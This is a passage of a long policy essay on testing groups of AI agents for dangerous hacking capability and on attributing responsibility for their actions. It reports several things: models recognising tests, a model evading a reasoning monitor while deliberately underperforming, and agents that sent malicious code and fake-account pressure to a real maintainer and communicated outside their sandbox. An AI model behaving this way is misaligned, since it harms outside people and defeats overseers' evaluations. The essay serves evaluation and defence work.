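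The higher of the two prohibitions, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes in Keep the Future Human, applies to an AI system made up "of connected neural networks and other software". Without the word "connected", a chatbot talking to five million people at once would reach the limit, although their conversations have nothing to do with one another. Regulators still have to decide what counts as a connection, which is the boundary problem again. An owner could also divide the work between several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. And because better models and software do more with the same computing, a fixed limit would allow more capability every year.

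Counting running time catches an agent or series of agents that works quietly for months, which the other two counts can miss. But a limit on each agent's running time is the easiest of the three to avoid, because the owner can stop one agent and give its notes to a fresh copy. The limit would also burden harmless agents that monitor a warehouse's stock or a website's traffic all year, and it would miss a large group that finishes in a day.

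Multiplying agents by hours removes some of these loopholes. A thousand agents working for an hour and one agent working for about six weeks both come to 1,000 agent-hours. But the thousand agents are more dangerous when defenders can respond within a day, so a rule would need to limit how quickly agent-hours are used as well as the total.

These counts are therefore best used to choose which groups to test. A regulator might require a test when a group's agents together use more than a set amount of computing over 30 days. It could weight stronger models more heavily and set a separate limit for short bursts. Most groups of agents that do office work or plan weddings would stay below the threshold. Two agents with a map of a hospital's network and a stolen password would stay below it too, so access to sensitive systems or data should also trigger a test, however small the group.

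## How evaluators could test an assembled system

Evaluators already have most of the methods they need to test a group of agents, but they rarely combine them. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model dozens of helpers but published no comparison with a single agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured in detail how results improve with computing budget, but mostly for agents working alone. A careful test that combined these approaches would cost several hundred times what the attacker evaluators are worried about could spend on one attempt. It could show convincingly that a group has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the group lacks it.

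### The evidence on Astra

One working attack on a hardened browser proves that a system can produce one, whatever its success rate, which made OpenAI's decision about Astra easier. OpenAI obtained the attacks on a browser and an operating system using Codex, its scaffold for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 subagents. If all 64 had worked for the full 41 hours that the browser attack took, the total would have been 2,624 agent-hours, or more than 15 weeks of continuous work for one agent. The real total was probably lower, but OpenAI has not published it or the number of attempts behind the two successes.

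That was enough to place Astra at the Critical level. A failure would have been inconclusive, because the model might have lacked the ability or the subagents might have organised themselves badly. The result is also a poor baseline for later models. If the next one breaks into the browser in 20 hours, the improvement could come from the model or from a better scaffold.

Some of OpenAI's automated tests are easier to interpret. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a finished program operates without seeing its source code. OpenAI gave each model four independent attempts and counted the tokens from all four, which in effect tests four isolated copies. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and used about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7%. OpenAI describes no similar test in which the copies could exchange results.

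Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also doesn't specify how many agents worked on each challenge or what budget they had. It reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. One of Astra's successes was an attack on a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular states clearly that it had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so the attack would not have fully compromised an ordinary installation.

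Anthropic begins its risk assessments with the capabilities of individual models. For Mythos 5.1, it tested several versions saved during training, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Its nearest equivalent to a group test used five teams of people, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two teams with plant disease specialists from the three without. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But Anthropic doesn't describe any team that worked without it, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped.

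Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the general capabilities it tested for Opus 5, alongside coding and computer use. So it has a way to run groups of agents, which it could also use in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework does not specify the number of agents. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that better multi-agent evaluations are the first thing needed to manage the risks of interacting agents.

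### How scores rise with budget

AISI tests models on two simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expects even larger budgets to raise the scores further.

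On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. The newest models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million.

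Since adding agents is one way to spend more tokens, part of a group's apparent advantage may come from its position on these curves.

AISI's ranges give an agent network access from the start, and AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. This omission is especially important when testing groups. Two hundred agents could try every possible route at once without being penalised for the alerts they set off. They would also get no benefit from acting before defenders could respond, although speed may be their main advantage over a single agent. AISI plans to add active defences.

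### The attacker, the budget and the arrangements

A group test starts with a description of the attacker. For example, the attacker might be a criminal gang that breaks into company networks and can spend $1,000 on computing for each target. It has two days before defenders respond and only one try, because a failed attack puts them on alert. The threshold is success against 30% of targets. These figures are illustrative, but an evaluator has to choose some, including the number of tries. The number of tries matters because a gang that could make ten independent tries at the same target unnoticed would get in about 65% of the time, even if each try had only a 10% chance of success.

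The evaluator then needs one unit for the budget. METR (2026) measures spending in money but notes that it can also be measured in time or tokens. An evaluator who counts tokens should weight them, because some cost far more than others. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each output token as two ordinary input tokens, and each cached input token (text the model has recently processed and stored) as a tenth of one. Agents constantly reread their own notes and instructions, so a run might use 1 million output tokens, 4 million new input tokens and 95 million cached ones. With these weights, those 100 million tokens count as 15.5 million ordinary input tokens.

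Next, the evaluator chooses a few plausible arrangements of agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares a single agent, a lead agent whose helpers work in isolation, and a lead agent whose helpers share a channel, all with the same hacking tools. The lead agent decides how many helpers to start, which is realistic because an attacker could leave that choice to the model. But the two kinds of group may then differ in size as well as in communication. To isolate the effect of communication, the evaluator should also run both with the same fixed number of helpers.

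Most existing tasks were designed for one agent. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups, adapts some of them by splitting a task among several agents or building a scenario with several goals. In a capability test, splitting the task by hand could give the group a plan that the single agent has to find for itself. It is fairer to give the group the whole task and let it divide the work.

Good records let evaluators repeat the test later. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) treats each pairing of scaffold and model as a separate system and lists the exact version of both. For a group, the evaluator should also record how many agents ran, which ones could message each other, and how many tokens each agent used.

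### Baselines, group size and removing parts

The matched baseline, a single-agent run with the group's whole budget, needs to be set up as carefully as the group. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. Using ten runs instead of one raised the average score from 42% to 61% on a test of expert knowledge, but only from 67% to 70% on a software test called SWE-Bench Pro. On a mathematics test, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. The study didn't make this comparison for hacking tasks. An evaluator should therefore try both one long run and several shorter ones as the baseline, and use whichever scores higher.

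The evaluator also varies the number of agents. The first series of tests keeps the total budget fixed to measure collective gain. With 100 million tokens, ten agents have 10 million each, but 200 agents have only 500,000 each. That may be too few for any of them to get far, since McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help only once each has enough tokens to make progress. In a second series, the budget grows with the number of agents to show what an attacker with more money could do.

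The evaluator then removes communication, memory and specialists from the best group in turn. To remove communication, the evaluator can have agents post to a board that the others cannot read, so that they still spend tokens on writing messages. To remove memory, the evaluator deletes the agents' notes whenever a fresh copy takes over. Specialists can be replaced with general agents that have the same tools between them. These removals show how much the group depends on each part, but not what share of the group's performance each part accounts for.

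Evaluators should let some of the weaker arrangements run past the two-day limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended the time limit on command-line tasks to as much as 32 times the original, and most of the difference between scaffolds disappeared. If the single agent catches up with the group after ten days, the group's advantage is speed, which still matters to a gang that has only two days.

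### How many runs the test needs

Suppose that the single agent truly succeeds 10% of the time and the group 30%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. A standard formula gives the number of runs for each arrangement:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

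At 100 million tokens per run and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each run costs $1,000, so 62 runs cost $62,000 for each arrangement. If the group's true rate is only 20%, the evaluator needs about 199 runs of each arrangement, which cost $199,000 per arrangement.

A run of the whole group counts as one observation, even if it contains 200 agents, because the agents influence one another. Running the test 62 times against one network measures only the chance of breaking into that network. To learn about the gang's targets in general, the evaluator should use several networks and test every arrangement of agents on the same ones.

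Running every arrangement 62 times would be wasteful, so the evaluator could start by screening eight: the two baselines, plus groups of 10, 50 and 200 agents, with each size tested both under an orchestrator and as peers. The table gives the cost of screening these eight and then studying the best.

| Stage | Runs | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen eight arrangements, 10 runs each | 80 | 8 billion | $80,000 |
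| Retest the best group and best baseline, 62 runs each | 124 | 12.4 billion | $124,000 |
| Remove communication, memory and specialists, 62 runs each | 186 | 18.6 billion | $186,000 |
| Total | 390 | 39 billion | $390,000 |

The second stage has to use fresh runs because the arrangement that did best in the first may just have been lucky. If all eight arrangements truly succeed 20% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed in four or more of its ten runs. If each run lasted two days and the evaluator could manage 30 at once, the whole test would take 26 days, about as long as OpenAI took to settle its finding on Astra.

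Real tokens can be much cheaper. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, while a full run at the illustrative price would cost $500. But if the evaluator defines the attacker by money, cheaper tokens don't make the test cheaper. At AISI's average cost, the gang's $1,000 would buy around 5 billion tokens, and the evaluator would have to test the group with that many. The 390 runs would still cost 390 times what the attacker can spend on one target.

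Small tests are especially weak when every run fails. If a group fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. To bring it below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 failures in a row. Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate when some of them succeed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of AISI's 10 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, which is consistent with a rate from 7% to 65%. These results show that both models can complete the range, but not which is better at it.

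### Extrapolating to richer attackers

If the attacker could spend $100,000 on a target, the same 390 runs would cost $39 million. The evaluator would have to run smaller tests and extrapolate. McFadyen and colleagues provide a useful measure, the rate at which the score is still rising when the budget runs out:

rate = (score at full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as nearly flat. Suppose the group succeeds in 15 of 62 runs by 50 million tokens and in 19 by 100 million. Its score has risen from 24.2% to 30.6%, a rate of about 21 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, ten times the budget would raise its expected score to about 52%.

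That forecast depends on only four runs, the ones that succeeded in the second half of the budget. Allowing for chance, the rate could be anywhere from 6 to 52 points, which would put the forecast between 37% and 83%. A cautious developer would act if the upper end of that range crossed the threshold. It could narrow the range with more runs, or with a few very expensive ones at the larger budget. The straight line is also only a guess. The group may face a step it can't complete with any number of tokens, or it may start to succeed much more often once it has enough tokens to finish.

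AISI is trying to forecast the results of runs that use many tokens from runs that use few. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more tokens stop helping an agent complete harder tasks. It has found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. A task that takes a person an hour requires millions of tokens, and one that takes a week requires billions. A test with 100 million tokens would therefore reveal little about an attack that takes an expert a week.

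Goemans and colleagues think evaluators may be better able to predict what a group of agents would do with more tokens than what it would do with an improved scaffold. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the test as scaffolds improve. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public benchmark rankings and code-sharing sites for new methods. A repeat can be smaller than the full test, since about 20 runs of each arrangement are enough to detect a jump from 10% to 50%. A new version of an existing model also justifies a repeat. AISI's first success on Cooling Tower came from a later version of Mythos Preview.

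### Arrangements and group sizes that the test leaves out

Eight arrangements are a tiny sample of what an attacker could try. If one plausible arrangement in twenty is much better than the rest, a random eight has only a 34% chance of including at least one of them. Evaluators can improve that chance by letting the lead agent organise its own helpers, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They could also pay outside teams to build the most effective group they can on harmless tasks, then test the winning designs on dangerous ones.

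Some behaviour may appear only in large groups. OpenAI tested Astra with up to 64 subagents, while about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the illustrative price, a run with a thousand agents using 10 million tokens each would cost $100,000. Ten runs would cost $1 million and could still miss an attack that succeeds a quarter of the time. A staged test costs less. The evaluator runs groups of 10, 50 and 200 on the dangerous task, then one or two groups of a thousand on a harmless task with a similar structure, such as finding planted flaws in a large program. The largest runs would show whether the agents still share work effectively and whether they do things that the smaller groups didn't. This test would still miss changes that appear only when a large group works on a dangerous task.

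Monitoring after release can catch some of what testing misses. OpenAI has extended its internal monitoring of Astra's tool use to customers. When planning its safeguards against misuse, the company also considered users who combine harmless-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. Developers could use monitoring records to compare customers' groups of agents with the groups they tested. If the largest test had 200 agents and a customer is running 2,000 on security work, the developer has a good reason to test again. The developer can't see groups that run on someone else's hardware, so monitoring works best for models that customers can reach only through the developer.

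### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested could hide its capabilities. AISI put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In a group, one agent that makes such a discovery can tell the rest. The agents in the July incident similarly used their message board to share guesses about how the test would score them.

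OpenAI examined deliberate underperformance by instructing Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. Part of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in its products, which also reads a model's actions, caught almost none for either model. The company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. These tests show that Astra can hide its ability when instructed, but not that it does so by choice.

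Some precautions can partly solve this problem. Evaluators can use real software as a target, as Irregular does, so that less of the setting looks artificial. They can also compare a group's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks that need the same skills. A group that finds flaws easily in a harmless program but never in a power company's software may be holding back. Outside testers need a model's full reasoning for these checks. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

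Success in a test is good evidence of an ability, because a model can't fake a working exploit. A group that does badly may have failed deliberately, so evaluators need a wider margin for poor results, particularly if the group's members have mentioned that they might be in a test.

### Access to other companies' models

An attacker can combine models from several companies, but a developer usually tests only its own. *Agent in a Bottle* even prevents each agent from calling any other model, so that newer models don't benefit from having more of them available. This restriction is sensible for comparing models, but a test that uses it would miss a dangerous combination.

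Models that anyone can download are the most convenient substitutes for rivals' products. AISI reports that they now trail the leading models on its cyber tests by less than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but warns that they may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. A developer that tests with them would learn roughly what a mixed group could have done with the leading models of several months earlier, and would need to allow a margin for the difference.

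Developers could also test one another's models. Goemans and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have already done this for alignment. A government institute may be better placed, because rivals have commercial reasons to limit what they share. AISI has tested models from both companies, including one that Anthropic had not released. It could test a group containing both companies' models without giving either company access to the other's.

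### Keeping the test from causing harm

Testing dangerous agents can itself do damage, as AISI discovered in July 2026. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI made 122 attempts with seven models on its two ranges and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) explains that internet access was on and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

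The simplest precaution is to disconnect the test from the internet. OpenAI tested Astra on a newer version of ExploitGym that stays offline and doesn't let agents install software while they work. The July agents had communicated through the service for downloading software. An evaluator who wants agents to communicate should give them one channel that staff can read and shut off, and check that no other shared service accepts messages.

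An agent isolated from the internet may realise more easily that it is in a test. A simulated internet reduces this problem. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that AISI later tested Astra with simulated software maintainers, and the model tried to attack them too. Because these maintainers were simulated, nobody outside the test was at risk.

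The evaluator also has to know that the isolation will hold. OpenAI built 22 challenges from the kinds of software it uses to run programs, read files and control network traffic. Astra broke through 10 of them and Sol through one. OpenAI says its real systems surround this software with further layers of protection. AISI used leading models to search its own research platform for weaknesses, and one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, much less than a group test would cost.

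Evaluators should enlarge the group in stages, starting with a few agents and with safeguards on. At each stage, they should check the records for attempts to leave the test environment before removing safeguards or adding agents. A person should be able to stop every agent at once, and automatic monitors should do so if an agent tries to access anything outside the test environment. OpenAI promised in August to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run its riskier tests. Those organisations may have less experience than the developer in containing a large group of agents.

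A successful test can produce attacks that remain dangerous after it ends. While working on a set of recently published flaws, Astra found two previously unknown ones, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Evaluators of a large group should expect many such discoveries and decide in advance who will store, report and eventually delete the attacks.

In biology, the danger of a real attempt could far outweigh the value of what the evaluator would learn. OpenAI avoided this danger in one of its tests by asking Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments that academics had done but not yet published. The experiments used modified viruses that could not reproduce. A group of agents could take the same kind of test without anyone making anything new, but the test would measure only how well the group predicts results, not whether it could guide someone through the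 laboratory work.

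## Dividing a group's capability among its parts

Evaluators can calculate how much each part of an assembled system adds to its capability. The results can help them decide where to put a safeguard, but different methods assign the same part very different shares. A freely available substitute can also reduce a dangerous part's share to zero. Investigators can also try to trace a particular failure to one agent. On the best-known benchmark, the best methods find the right agent about 70% of the time and the exact step about half the time. Neither kind of result can establish who is to blame.

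### Three questions called attribution

People use the word "attribution" for three different questions:

- *Contribution*: which parts make the capability possible?
- *Causation*: which part's actions led to a particular outcome?
- *Responsibility*: who is to blame for it?

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' message board and combined budget added to the group's capability. One agent found exposed credentials, which led to the first breach. Responsibility lies with people and companies, including OpenAI, which ran the test. The agents themselves can't bear legal responsibility because they are not legal entities (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

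An answer to one question may reveal little about the others. A stolen dataset can contribute a great deal to an attack even if its owner did nothing wrong. An agent can take the step that completes a break-in even if any of a hundred others would have taken it a minute later.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose that an attacker links an orchestrator (A), a specialist model that writes exploits (B) and a dataset about the target's systems (T). An evaluator runs every combination through a cyber test with a threshold of 50 points:

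| Parts | A | B | T | A and B | A and T | B and T | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 60 |

Only the full assembly crosses the threshold. The simplest measure of a part's contribution is *leave-one-out*, the fall in the score when the evaluator removes that part. Without A the score falls from 60 to 5, so A contributes 55. By the same method B contributes 40 and T contributes 30.

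These contributions add up to 125, more than twice the group's score of 60, because many of the points depend on more than one part. Working separately, the parts score 15 points in total. Another 25 points require a particular pair, and the last 20 require all three parts. Leave-one-out counts the pairs' points twice and the last 20 three times, so the total is 15 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 20 = 125.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. The evaluator imagines assembling the system one part at a time, notes how much each part adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

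| Order of assembly | A adds | B adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, T | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A, T, B | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| B, A, T | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B, T, A | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| T, A, B | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| T, B, A | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 29.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 |

The averages add up to 60, apart from rounding. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the method to reward agents in training. It calls the result fair because the shares always add up to the total, agents that contribute equally receive equal shares, and an agent that makes no difference receives nothing.

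This kind of fairness has little to do with thresholds. T has the smallest share, yet the system can't cross the threshold without it. If the evaluator gives a combination 1 point for crossing and 0 for falling short, each part's Shapley value is one third, because all three are equally necessary. Similar measures exist for voting. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that influence in voting depends on being able to change the result, not just on being present.

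The Shapley value is also expensive to calculate. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 7 for three parts and 1,023 for ten. At 62 runs per combination and $1,000 per run, as in the earlier test plan, ten parts would cost more than $63 million to test. The evaluator would also need a good arrangement for every combination, because a badly connected part could wrongly seem unimportant.

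The calculation is easy but uninformative for identical copies. Each of the five hundred copies in the opening example has a Shapley value of one five-hundredth of the group's score. A copy's leave-one-out contribution is probably close to zero, since 499 copies can do almost everything that 500 can.

### When a part has a substitute

Now suppose somebody publishes a model that anyone can download and that does B's job equally well. If the evaluator removes B, the attacker uses the substitute and the score stays at 60. B's leave-one-out contribution has fallen from 40 to zero, although B is the same model and the system is as dangerous as before. The substitute's contribution is also zero, because B could replace it. Removing both would still cut the score by 40.

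The Shapley value has a milder form of the same problem. If having both specialists is no better than having one, B's share falls from 19.2 to 6.7 and the substitute also gets 6.7. The shares of A and T rise to 33.3 and 13.3 although neither has changed.

This matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't take them back. Goemans and colleagues argue that controls on companies' private models depend largely on those models staying ahead of open-weight ones. More computing can narrow the gap. In one of their examples, an open model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers improved how it used extra computing when answering. Once an open model can do B's job, restricting B no longer prevents this attack, so a safeguard has to protect A or T instead.

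A rule based on marginal contribution would judge each model by what it adds to what is already available. That is a sensible way for a developer to decide whether withdrawing its model today would make anyone safer, but a poor test of which developers should have duties. The developers of B and the substitute could each truthfully say that their own model adds nothing, and the rule would exempt both. It would also reward a developer for waiting until a rival had released something similar. A better rule would treat interchangeable models as a class and be based on what an attacker could do without any of them.

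Even a small marginal contribution can take the system across the threshold. If the full system scored 45 with the substitute and 60 with B, B's 15 extra points would be enough to cross it.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

Finding what caused a particular outcome requires evidence from the run that produced it. Most research on this concerns ordinary failures, such as a group giving a wrong answer, because developers want to know what to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the *decisive error* and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

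People also find it difficult to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. In 2025, the best accuracy achieved by automated methods was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

Results have improved greatly since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step by mapping how each step uses information from earlier ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0% for a method that picks out unusual steps and then has a language model judge them. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and other current models also do fairly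 well when simply asked to find the error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the points where one agent uses another's work. *ReCast* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

The table separates the benchmark's short logs, which average 9 steps, from its long ones, which average 29.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
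|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | 72% | 59% | 72% | 31% |
| Guo and colleagues | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |
| Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| *ReCast* | Not reported | 45% | Not reported | 33% |
| Random step, from *ReCast* | Not reported | 16% | Not reported | 6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, and the Opus 5 figures appear to come from about half of the logs. But every method finds the exact step much less often in long logs, and even the long logs are far shorter than the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

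A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, produces much higher scores. Its creators inserted an error into each run, so they know where it is. *ReCast* reports 91.4% accuracy in identifying the step with the error, and Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on a sample of 300 runs. Some of these successes may not involve finding the cause. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the benchmark's systems, even though it read one step at a time and couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run. In one system, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. The lower scores on naturally occurring failures are therefore a better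 guide to real investigations.

Natural failures are hard to trace partly because the step that looks worst may not be where the trouble began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an early wrong click opened an irrelevant page and the agents spent many later steps trying to recover. Those attempts can look more faulty than the click. An investigator also has to distinguish an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer.

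Looking for a single decisive error may be a mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps contributing to a failure, and *POIROT* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for using short cases with few agents and no combined faults. When a dangerous group carries out an attack, the agents have succeeded, so investigators would have to find the steps that made the attack work, which these benchmarks don't test.

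### Replaying the run

Investigators can't tell from reading a log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators should restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and let the run continue. Investigators should also check that an unchanged copy behaves like the original.

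That check matters because a saved copy can look perfect and still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another every time, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved copies didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

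Investigators could replay a small group inside one company this way, but they couldn't restore Hugging Face's servers, the internet and several hundred agents to a particular minute in July. They would also face the substitute problem again. If they removed the agent that found the exposed credentials, another might find them an hour later, and investigators would conclude from the replay that the first agent made no difference, even though its discovery led to the actual breach.

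### Agent identifiers and shared logs

An investigator first has to know which agent did what. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier. The identifier could link subagents to the agent that created them, so an orchestrator couldn't hide a harmful task by dividing it among helpers. A separate step called *identity binding* would link the agent to a person or company, as a registry links a car's licence plate to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when a court or other authorised body needs it.

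Existing tools can trace only part of an agent's activity. Chan and colleagues explain that a login token identifies a user to one service but can't connect an agent's activity across several, and that many users can share an internet address. With common identifiers, companies could match their logs and reconstruct a chain of agents that no single owner can see in full. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that record each delegation back to a human or organisation. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further by proposing cryptographic proof of who operates an agent, which program it runs and what the program did.

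Tracing is more accurate when logs are more complete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compares logs that contain only agents' outputs with fuller ones that include their inputs and surroundings. The fuller logs improved results by up to 76.5%, according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026). *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* hid a random 20% of the text fields, and accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points, or 4.7 points when the paper's own method selected the evidence. Someone covering up an attack would delete the most revealing records instead of random ones, so the loss could be much greater.

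Falsified records can be worse than missing ones because they can point to the wrong party. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal identifiers, and that people could strip identity information from content. Cryptography makes identifiers harder to forge, but it can't show whether the person who logged in to an account was its rightful owner. An agent with enough access might also alter its own log, so logs should be kept on a system the agent can't edit. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers have no reason to use identifiers or keep logs. Online services could refuse agents without identifiers, but Chan and colleagues note that this would be difficult where agents share a service with ordinary software, and that identifiers could help attackers choose valuable targets.

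### Choosing a safeguard and assigning blame

These figures are most useful for choosing a safeguard. In the example with no substitute for B, the system scores 5 without A, 20 without B and 30 without T, so removing any one part keeps it below the threshold of 50. T may be the best part to protect despite its small share, if one laboratory holds the dataset and can restrict access to it. Leave-one-out is more useful here than the Shapley value because it shows how much an attacker would have to improve the remaining parts for the system to cross the threshold again. Protecting two parts is safer than protecting one. If separate controls on A and T each stop 80% of attackers, and their failures are independent, only 4% of attackers get both parts.

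Failure tracing can also guide repairs even if it is sometimes wrong. A developer that examines hundreds of failures can look for the handoffs that most often go wrong, although a method that regularly blames later steps would still mislead the developer. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve the written guidance that agents follow, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same process without the diagnoses.

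Blaming someone for a particular attack requires much stronger evidence. A method with 72% accuracy identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. Even a perfect method would only identify an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that an employee who used the agent, a manager who reviewed its actions and their company might all bear some responsibility.

Contribution shares also measure blame poorly. The example leaves out the attacker, without whom nobody would have assembled the system. If the evaluator adds the attacker as a fourth part and scores every combination without the attacker at zero, the attacker's Shapley value is 20.8 out of 60. About two thirds of the blame for a deliberate attack would then fall on the software and the data. The shares also depend on how the evaluator counts the parts. If the original dataset came as two files that were useless separately, its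 total share would rise from 11.7 to 16.7, even though neither its contents nor its owner's conduct had changed.

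## Who must act when a group crosses a threshold

Different parties are best placed to test, report and stop a dangerous group of agents. The deployer that runs the group can usually stop it fastest, the integrator that built it knows most about how its agents work together, and the model's developer can often watch many groups at once. Current laws put most duties about dangerous capabilities on the developer. A company that links five hundred copies of somebody else's model without training anything itself has almost none of these duties. Extending the law to such companies would help, but it would do little to stop criminals who run freely available models on their own computers.

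### What each party can know and stop

Suppose a start-up builds a tool in which five hundred copies of a developer's model search for software flaws. A consultancy runs the tool for a bank, and a cloud company hosts the copies. The agents buy information from other firms' agents in an online marketplace. After an update, the tool can break into well-defended systems without human help. No single copy can do this, but the group's ability would cross the developer's cyber threshold if the threshold applied to groups.

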